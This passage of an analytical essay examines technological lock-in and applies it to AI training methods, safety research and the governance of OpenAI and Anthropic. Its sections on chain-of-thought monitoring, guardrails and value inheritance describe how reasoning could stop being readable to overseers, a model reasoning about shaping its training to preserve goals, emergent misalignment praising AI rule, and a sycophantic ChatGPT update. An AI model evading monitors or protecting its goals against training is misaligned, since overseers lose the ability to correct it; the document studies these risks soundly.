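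The extra adopter is worth the same five percentage points throughout the contest, and nothing afterwards. When T is 10, the contest lasts for 100 adopters on average. The chance that it is still open is about 37% after 100 adopters and about 3% after 300. Acting early is valuable here mainly because nobody knows when the contest will end.

Reversing the result soon becomes expensive. If A wins and then gains another 100 users, its lead is 110, and someone who naturally prefers B would need a subsidy of 20 to choose it, twice what B was worth to them at the start. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should help it at the outset, but warned that governments may find it hard to tell which technology will be better in the end. Trying out many unknown technologies is also costly.

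The model leaves out some ways of avoiding this outcome. In the model, users can't delay their choice, they don't consider what others will choose later, and nobody owns either technology. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from experience eventually run out.

### The urn model

A simpler model starts with one red ball and one black ball in an urn. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each draw makes the colour drawn more likely to come up again.

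After two draws, the chance that both were red is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance that both were black is also one third, which leaves one third for one of each. The urn is therefore equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) shows that this pattern continues however many draws there are. In the long run, red's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

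Red's expected long-run share is the same as its share at the start. One extra red ball therefore has a large effect on a nearly empty urn and a small effect on a full one:

| Balls of each colour before adding one red | Red's expected long-run share | Chance that red ends up in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 59% |
| 50 | 50.5% | 54% |

The ordinary urn doesn't produce a complete winner, unlike the competition in Arthur's model. The effect of an extra ball also shrinks gradually, with no sudden cutoff. If drawing a colour raised its chances more steeply, one colour would eventually make up almost all the balls in the urn.

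A different rule makes the starting position irrelevant in the long run. Mailler describes an urn in which every draw adds balls of both colours, in numbers that depend on the colour drawn. The two colours end up in a ratio of about 63 to 37 even if the urn starts with a million red balls and one black. A steady supply of the colour that is behind is enough to wash out the early lead. An early lead in AI methods would fade similarly if researchers kept developing alternatives regardless of which method was ahead.

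### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of persistence is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriters tended to jam when the metal bars that carried the letters swung up in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams, and in 1873 the gunmaker Remington agreed to manufacture the machine.

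The QWERTY layout had only a small lead at first. Americans owned perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and Remington's typewriter business had come close to bankruptcy two years earlier. Rival companies then sold machines without the typebars that jammed. Some had a keyboard whose main row contained ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

Touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, gave QWERTY its decisive advantage because the first touch typists used Remington's QWERTY keyboard. David argues that three conditions then locked the layout in. First, the machine and the skill depended on each other, since a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its keyboard. Second, as more typists learned QWERTY, offices with QWERTY machines could hire more easily, which led more people to learn it. Third, retraining a typist was expensive, while changing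 the keys on a new machine was cheap. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of rival designs therefore began to offer QWERTY.

David also thought the industry had chosen the wrong keyboard. In 1932 August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a layout on which typists later set many speed records, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists to use it would pay for itself within ten days. However, *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse. According to the Independent Institute, Dvorak ran the Navy experiments himself. In 1956 the US General Services Administration compared the two layouts and found that typists were no faster on Dvorak's.

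The QWERTY layout suited the typewriters of the 1870s. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports a test on a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, which counted how often consecutive letters came from neighbouring typebars, which could jam. There were 146 such pairs with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak's layout. The paper concludes that QWERTY was neither an accident nor inferior given the technology of the time.

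This does much more to explain why Sholes chose the layout than why people still use it on machines that can't jam. Kay's earlier paper, *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), found strong support for the view that QWERTY was path-dependent. The keyboard is good evidence that a standard can outlive its original purpose by more than a century, though it is poor evidence that this does society much harm.

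### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is an example with higher stakes. Most of the world's nuclear power comes from light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. But in the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

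The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), traced the lead of light-water reactors to the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, needed a compact power source for submarines and chose a light-water reactor for the *Nautilus*, launched in 1954. The American government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, and the fastest way to build one was to adapt naval technology. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

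General Electric and Westinghouse then sold light-water plants at fixed prices, accepting heavy losses to build the market, and American support helped the design spread to Europe. Engineers learned from each new plant how to build the next one. In 1969 France gave up its own gas-cooled design in favour of light water.

Cowan doubted that light water was the best technology, but this is hard to test because nobody built as many of the alternatives. Britain stayed with gas cooling for much longer, with discouraging results. Construction of the Dungeness B plant began in 1965, and it first produced electricity in 1983. Gas-cooled reactors may have been worse, or British engineers may have had too few orders to learn from, as the theory of increasing returns would predict.

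The case shows more clearly that an early customer's needs can differ from those of the people who later depend on the technology. Rickover wanted a reactor that would fit in a submarine, which electricity companies did not need.

### When persistence is a mistake

Technologies persist for many reasons, and often it does no harm. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three degrees of path dependence:

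- **First-degree:** An early choice has lasting effects, but nothing better was available. If two video formats are equally good and one becomes the standard by chance, buyers lose nothing.
- **Second-degree:** The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
- **Third-degree:** People end up with the worse technology even though someone knew, or could have found out, that a better one was available at an acceptable cost.

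Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare. One reason is that someone who knows about a better technology can often make money from it. They illustrate this with an example of Arthur's in which the first user gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B improves faster and overtakes A after 30 adoptions. Users who consider only today's payoff would always choose A. But if each technology had an owner and 100 users were expected, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them, while B's owner could spend up to 2,090 and so outbid A's owner.

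The competition between video recorders also shows that a company can lose a long lead. Sony had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years with its Betamax machine, which at first could record for only one hour. In 1977 RCA began selling a rival VHS machine that recorded for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Buyers switched formats because they wanted to record whole films and football games.

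Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets and found no case in which people stayed with an inferior product, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts. This is weaker evidence about technologies that are expensive to replace, because an experiment can't easily reproduce years of training or a national network of power stations.

The argument about owners is also less reassuring when the benefit is safety. A company can charge its customers for a faster AI system, but it can't charge everyone in the world for a lower risk of catastrophe, so a company with a safer system may be unable to outbid a rival with a more dangerous one. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that writers on path dependence cite missing markets and people not yet born as reasons a better path may lose.

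Their test is still useful for AI because it depends on what people knew and what else they could have done. If nobody can tell which of two training methods is safer, choosing the worse one is regrettable but not yet an avoidable error. Researchers can change this by comparing the methods while both are still easy to adopt. The comparison would be valuable even if the researchers had no influence over the final choice.

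### Why research follows the leader

Researchers decide which technologies improve, and they have reasons to favour the technology that is already ahead. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues modelled this in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), using an economy with a clean technology and a dirty one, where scientists work on whichever offers more profit. An improvement to the larger sector reaches more customers, and an improvement to the more advanced technology starts from a better base. But goods from the less advanced sector are scarcer and sell for more, which attracts some research to it.

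If customers can easily substitute one technology for the other, the advantages of size and quality outweigh the higher price. When research is equally difficult in both sectors, the comparison is approximately:

profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = (clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^((1 − α) × (ε − 1))

Here α is the share of income that goes to machines, and ε measures how easily customers can switch between the sectors. With α at one third and ε at 3, the exponent is 4/3. If clean technology is 80% as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns about 74% as much as dirty research, so a subsidy that raises its profits by 35% is enough to attract the scientists.

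If the government waits ten years, during which dirty technology improves by 2% a year and clean technology stands still, clean productivity falls to 66% of dirty productivity. The subsidy then has to raise profits by about 75% and last longer, which makes it more expensive. If all the scientists move and clean technology then improves by 2% a year, it catches up in about 11 years with an immediate start, or about 21 years from the end of the delay. Once clean technology is ahead, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, so a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect.

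There is some evidence for this outside the model. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al., 2016), a study of car industry patents across 80 countries, found that companies with a history of clean innovation tended to produce more of it, and that the same was true of dirty innovation. Higher fuel prices moved companies toward clean technology.

The result reverses if the technologies are complements, so that each is more useful alongside the other. Research then shifts back to whichever is behind, because its scarcity makes improving it more valuable. Some AI methods are clearly complements. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, builds on pretraining, so better pretraining can make research on reinforcement learning more valuable. Training a system from scratch without human text is closer to a substitute for this combination,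 so it is more likely to lose researchers as the combination improves.

### Chips, software and AI methods

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Her main example is neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading AI. Researchers had developed many of the central ideas by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran these networks slowly. Graphics chips, designed for video games, were much better at the many simple calculations that neural networks need. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

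In Hooker's history, unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades, even though the idea later proved very successful. Lock-in can therefore be long and harmful, but it isn't always permanent. Neural networks eventually prevailed, partly because of an industry that had no interest in AI.

All three of David's conditions now apply to AI to some degree. Chips, software and models depend on one another, much as typewriters depended on typists. In 2007 Nvidia introduced software for programming its graphics chips. That software has benefited from years of work by its users, and a new chip has to compete with the result. Chip designers also build for the methods already in use. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A method that runs badly on current chips looks worse in experiments and attracts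 fewer researchers, so chip designers have little reason to support it.

The transformer benefited from being well suited to chips that do many calculations in parallel. Earlier language models mostly worked through a passage one word at a time, while a transformer can process all the words at once during training. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and within about three years it had displaced the older designs in most language research.

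The speed of that change is also evidence against lock-in. Researchers quickly abandoned the older designs when something better appeared, despite years of accumulated software and expertise. Methods have kept changing since. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to improve its step-by-step reasoning, and other companies soon adopted similar training. That same year, AI21 released Jamba, which combines transformer layers with layers from a newer architecture called Mamba, showing that researchers can mix architectures instead of choosing one.

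However, all of these changes took place within neural networks that run on parallel chips. Mamba's designers wrote it specifically to run fast on graphics chips, because an alternative that ignored those chips would have struggled to compete. The underlying choice of neural networks on parallel chips has lasted since about 2012, the transformer since about 2017, and many individual training techniques for only a year or two. These periods are much shorter than QWERTY's, and they don't establish that any of these choices is permanent.

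AI may also make some choices easier to reverse. Much of the work of moving to a different chip is rewriting software, which AI can increasingly do. But AI can't speed up the building of a chip factory as much. If AI research is automated in the order Forethought expects, with software first and chip production later, methods could change very quickly while the stock of chips changed slowly. Researchers could then explore many new ideas, but mainly those that ran well on hardware chosen years earlier.

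The length of these periods affects what an early effort can achieve. Someone who persuades a developer to adopt a safer training technique may have to do it again when the next technique arrives. Changing which operations chips perform efficiently could influence several generations of methods, but a new chip takes two or three years to develop, so its designers have to judge which methods will need support before they know how well those methods will work.

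## Early attempts to steer the methods used to build AI

New AI methods replace old ones so often that a safer method may not stay in use for long, but it can still do a lot of good if it is ready before a particular danger arrives. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) proposed a strategy based on this idea, called differential technological development. The strategy is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

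Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial value, at least if it doesn't require rare materials or big factories. A ban that a few people break may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a machine that copies itself in the wild. Governments and funders have more influence over how fast each technology develops, and sometimes over which comes first.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

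The risk from a new kind of AI depends on how long it exists without a reliable safeguard. Suppose the AI brings a 2% chance of catastrophe each year until the safeguard arrives, five years after the AI. The total risk is about 9.6%. Developing the safeguard two years sooner cuts this to 5.9%, and so does delaying the AI by two years. A discovery that brings both forward by two years doesn't change the total risk.

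Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recommend giving priority to safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, defines them as follows:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as code locks do for nuclear weapons.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying its source. Vaccines against engineered viruses are an example.
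- Substitute technologies do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

Solar power is the most encouraging precedent. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, total shipments must grow to 8.6 times their starting level to halve the price. That takes another 7.6 gigawatts when the total is 1 gigawatt, but another 760 when it is 100. Each early purchase therefore did far more than a later one to make solar power competitive.

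The locks on nuclear weapons are less encouraging. The United States began to require them in the 1960s, but the military resented them, installed them slowly, and may even have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that a safety feature often achieves little if engineers add it late. Encryption may turn out better. Quantum computers could one day break most current encryption, but the US standards agency published its first replacements in 2024, before anyone had a machine that could do it.

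AI is a harder case than any of these. Sandberg expects the strategy to work best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem and its effects are easy to judge, and worst with general-purpose technologies. Even specialists can misjudge much narrower inventions. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it to design stealth bombers.

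People can also disagree about the order in which technologies should arrive. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help manage the other dangers. Sandberg mentions this argument but thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe.

The strategy has one political advantage over a ban, because a single willing funder can be enough. If each of ten funders has a 20% chance of recognising a good safety project, the chance that at least one will pay for it is 89%. Bans are fragile for the same reason. If each of ten developers has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project to be safe, the chance that at least one will go ahead is also 89%.

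Funders can't do everything, however. Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the larger problem is aligning markets and institutions with this strategy. Sandbrink and colleagues say the strategy doesn't replace broader governance of innovation, and the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), lists regulation among the ways to carry out the strategy.

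### Learning from human feedback

The best-known attempt to give a safer AI method a head start is the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, so nobody has to define good behaviour exactly. Before 2017, most AI researchers thought this was impractical because human judgements are expensive. Paul Christiano, who had been writing about the idea since 2015, wanted to show that RLHF could work so that more people would study its deeper flaws.

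In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A second program, called a reward model, learned to give the clips scores that predicted these choices:

chance that people prefer A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If behaviour A scores one point higher than behaviour B, people are expected to prefer A 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. The AI then practised the behaviour that earned high scores. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated one-legged robot could do a backflip.

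OpenAI then adapted the method to language. In 2022, about 40 contractors helped train InstructGPT by writing sample answers and ranking answers the model had produced. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT later that year, and by the end of 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using human feedback to train their chatbots.

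Christiano defended this work in 2023. He argued that researchers need to solve simple alignment problems before they can study harder ones. He also argued that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same techniques. He thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

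A critic replied that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI. The critic argued that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, and that ChatGPT led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic thought this had brought advanced AI forward by 8–16 weeks, while Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought it forward by 1–4 weeks.

Christiano and the critic disagreed mainly about what companies would have done without RLHF. Christiano believed that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users. The critic took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but was relying on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained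 it. Christiano thought Microsoft had done the training badly.

Even if the critic's higher figure is right, it's uncertain whether RLHF did more harm than good. In the example above, bringing AI forward by 16 weeks while the safeguard stays on schedule adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk. The early work would make up for this if it also brought the safeguard forward by about four months. It's unclear whether it did. Christiano expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small versions of GPT-3, but they needed models roughly 100 times larger, which probably left much of the head start unused.

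RLHF may also have affected later governance. The critic worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race that would make AI harder to regulate. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford, and that startling AI products make the public more willing to regulate. Both effects are plausible, but nobody in the discussion had measured either.

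RLHF spread because it made AI more useful to customers, so companies would probably have adopted it eventually without help from safety researchers. Early work on a method makes more difference when companies would not have developed it themselves, but then they also have less reason to keep using it.

### Safety theory before anyone knew what kind of AI would arrive

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, began much earlier and assumed less about how engineers would build AI. During the 2010s it worked mainly on mathematical questions, such as how an ideal agent should make decisions or reason about itself. In 2016 its researchers published a well-regarded method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. But the leading companies did not build their systems from this theory. In 2020 MIRI said that the research programme it had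 started in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities.

This is roughly what we would expect from nearsightedness. Christiano thinks that much early alignment research dealt with problems that would have mattered only if learning from human feedback had needed far too much data. But some of the early questions have stayed relevant longer than their answers. In 2015, MIRI researchers and colleagues studied how to build an agent that would not resist correction, but could not find a fully satisfactory design. In 2026, OpenAI added explicit guidance on supporting human correction to its rules for AI.

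RLHF also began before its developers knew what kind of AI would dominate, since they first tested it on simulated robots and video games. It carried over to language models because it needs only two examples of behaviour and a person who can compare them. MIRI's theory often described an agent with precisely defined goals, which is unlike a system that learned from billions of pages of text.

### Keeping AI's reasoning readable

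Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can use another program to check the text for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write the paper.

The opportunity exists partly because of how transformers work. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word. To reason for longer, it must use the words it has already written as working memory, so at least some of its reasoning on a hard task must appear in the text. People can usually follow that text because the model learned from human writing. Developers also tend to reward only the final answer, so training puts little direct pressure on the model to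 make its reasoning look harmless.

Korbak and colleagues caution that readable reasoning does not prove a model is safe, because the model may do something simple but harmful without writing anything down, or may leave out the part that matters. They also describe ways the reasoning could become less useful to overseers. Much more training on final answers could make it drift from ordinary English. If developers reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, it may reveal less about how the model reached its decision. New architectures could let models do long chains of reasoning internally, without words.

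Whether readable reasoning lasts therefore depends on developers noticing its decline and treating it as a drawback. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that are easy to run: legibility, or whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, or whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish such measurements and consider them when choosing an architecture. If readability falls during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model.

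Competition could still make this hard to sustain. Suppose a company could save $100 million a year by switching to a model whose reasoning nobody can read. Readable reasoning saves the company $60 million by preventing accidents and saves everyone else $500 million. Switching would gain the company $40 million but leave society worse off. A law, or an agreement among developers, could change that incentive.

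Such a rule would need some flexibility. Korbak and colleagues think that training a model's reasoning directly might sometimes make the model safer, even if the reasoning text then becomes less reliable for oversight. A law could allow for this by requiring evidence of effective oversight rather than today's format.

### AI that predicts without acting

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI. The system would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to develop the idea.

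If Scientist AI works as designed, it would have no goals of its own that could lead it to deceive people or resist being shut down. But people could quite easily turn a very good predictor into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. They would have a strong commercial reason to do this, since customers already pay for AI that completes whole tasks. To replace these agents, Scientist AI would also have to overcome the increasing returns that favour the leading designs.

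Scientist AI may have better prospects as a guardrail, a use Bengio and colleagues also propose. It would estimate the chance that an agent's planned action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. In this role it would complement agents, so it would become more useful as companies used more of them.

Competition would push companies to switch off an inaccurate guardrail. If a guardrail wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, an agent that needs 500 actions to finish a job has a 39% chance of at least one needless interruption. With one error in 100,000, the chance is only 0.5%, and companies would be much more likely to leave the guardrail on. It would still have to be good enough to predict the consequences of plans made by very capable agents.

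### Written principles for AI behaviour

Companies also try to shape AI by publishing principles and training models to follow them. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in May 2024. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a major revision that included a commitment to intellectual freedom. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares the latest version with the approach of Anthropic, which trains its Claude models using a written constitution.

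OpenAI's newest Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026, 72 days after the previous one. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take actions with larger consequences, they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

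The principles may last longer than the wording. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which would teach a model little about difficult cases. A document affects a model only if the training works. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new version, and it is looking for training methods to help them absorb the principles.

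Competition affects some principles more than others. Customers want a model that understands what they mean, so a company that dropped this aim would lose business. They may be less keen on one that disagrees with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much, and said a new training signal based on users' ratings might have contributed. Principles that put other people's interests ahead of the user's are probably the most vulnerable, and may need support from employees, public opinion or the law.

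Publishing a company's AI principles makes it easier to organise support for them, because outsiders can see when the company weakens a commitment. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a public framework and says the company wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. A regulator could later require companies to publish such documents and test whether their models follow them, which would be easier than writing a complete set of principles from scratch.

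### How values can pass from one model to the next

Early choices about a model's values could also outlast the model. Developers often use existing models to write training examples for new ones or to grade their answers, and text from older models ends up on web pages that later models learn from.

Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 how easily a trait can spread from one model to another through training data. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers that had nothing to do with animals. A second model, trained on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different underlying models, so a developer may be able to stop a trait from spreading by starting with a new underlying model.

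Differences in the strength of this inheritance compound over time. If each generation keeps 80% of a trait, about a third of it remains after five generations; at 95%, more than three quarters remains. Nobody knows the real figure for a trait as complicated as honesty, and developers can change it by filtering the data or correcting the new model directly.

There are also early signs that models can reason about the effects of their own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, October 2026) reported that a Chinese model occasionally considered, without prompting, how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

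### Whether human text makes AI easier to align

Learning from human text may have been the most important early choice for safety. Forethought suggests that it makes current AI unusually safe. If so, the field passed a major branch point when this approach overtook its rivals. In 2017, learning without human data looked like a serious alternative. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

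InstructGPT provides some indirect evidence for Forethought's view. Its additional training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. Almost all the examples were in English, yet the model also became better at following instructions in other languages. This suggests that pretraining had already taught it what an instruction was, and that people only had to show it how to respond. The simulated robot of 2017, which had no pretraining, needed 900 comparisons to learn a backflip.

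But a model can learn what people value from human writing without acting on it, and that writing also contains plenty of lies and cruelty. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were bad, such as praise for AI ruling over humans. A model's broad understanding of human behaviour may therefore make the effects of both good and bad training spread further than developers intend.

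The comparison with a game-playing AI may also make the current approach look better than it is. Scientist AI would learn from human text too, but in a way meant to stop it from acquiring goals. If this worked, Scientist AI might be safer than today's agents, and human text alone would not explain the difference.

Developers are also moving away from the conditions Forethought describes. Korbak and colleagues point out that when training consisted of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, people had produced or judged nearly all the data that shaped a model. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers depends much less on people. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that for its Grok 4 model it had used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

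A model that starts with human text but gets most of its training on tasks a computer can grade may end up somewhere between a chatbot and a game-playing AI. Competition encourages developers to use more of this training because it has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Researchers could test whether the training makes alignment harder by giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of it, then measuring how much human feedback each copy needs to behave well in unfamiliar situations.

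## Early attempts to decide who builds AI and on what terms

The ownership of an AI company could last much longer than its training methods, which change every few years, because founders can write their terms into charters and contracts that are hard to amend. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this, and governments have tried to influence which companies and countries can build advanced AI.

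### OpenAI's founding terms

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Donors including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel pledged $1 billion, and Fortune (2015) reported that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. The company promised to make any advances public.

Research soon became much more expensive. In 2019 OpenAI said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise enough capital while serving its mission. It set up a company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

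In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. As TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts, the directors had no legal duty to increase profits, but Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff pressed them to reverse the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many held valuable equity in a company worth over $80 billion. Altman returned after five days and two of the directors who had fired him resigned, although nobody had changed the charter or won a court case. The board had the legal power to keep Altman out, but using it would have left the nonprofit in control of a company with hardly any staff.

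OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control altogether, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan in court. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reports that their prompting led OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge.

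OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose and the people the company affects, as well as its shareholders' money. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, as OpenAI explains, but most of the other early terms had gone:

| Early term | Position after October 2025 |
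|---|---|
| Nonprofit control (2015) | The Foundation still appoints the company's board |
| Public release of advances (2015) | OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed |
| Cap on investors' returns (2019) | No cap; the Foundation owns about 26% |
| No licence for Microsoft to use AGI (2019) | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models include those built after AGI |

Removing the cap changed how much the nonprofit could expect to receive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors put in $10 billion under a 100-fold cap and receive all payouts until they reach $1 trillion. If the company eventually pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the cap but would get $130 billion with a 26% stake. If the company pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $9 trillion under the cap and only $2.6 trillion with the stake. The stake is better up to a total payout of about $1.35 trillion.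 OpenAI gave up a term that mattered most if AGI produced enormous wealth, which is the case the founders of the capped company had in mind.

OpenAI's commitment to openness had weakened much earlier. In January 2016, a few weeks after its launch, its research director Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

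The attorneys general secured concessions beyond preserving the nonprofit's formal control. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the first plan, counts 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The most important requires the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The coalition still considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the original proposal.

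These terms may change again. In Fortune (2026), law professor Fried points out that the Foundation can veto decisions on safety and security, so he doubts that OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement matters much. He worries more that OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

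### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that would eventually let it elect most of the board.

Kingston, who works on business ethics, notes that directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board in April 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of the trust's four seats was vacant by early October, which left three trust directors and three others. The chief executive could break a tie.

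Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, keeps the trust and gives the founders more voting power. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, so this power is not one of the company's original terms.

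The trust and the founders control different decisions:

- The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.
- The founders normally elect the remaining directors and decide most other shareholder votes. If a majority of them can't agree, their share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders.

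The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which won't reduce their votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that their special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms when the founders' share is gone. This should slow a hostile takeover, because only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year.

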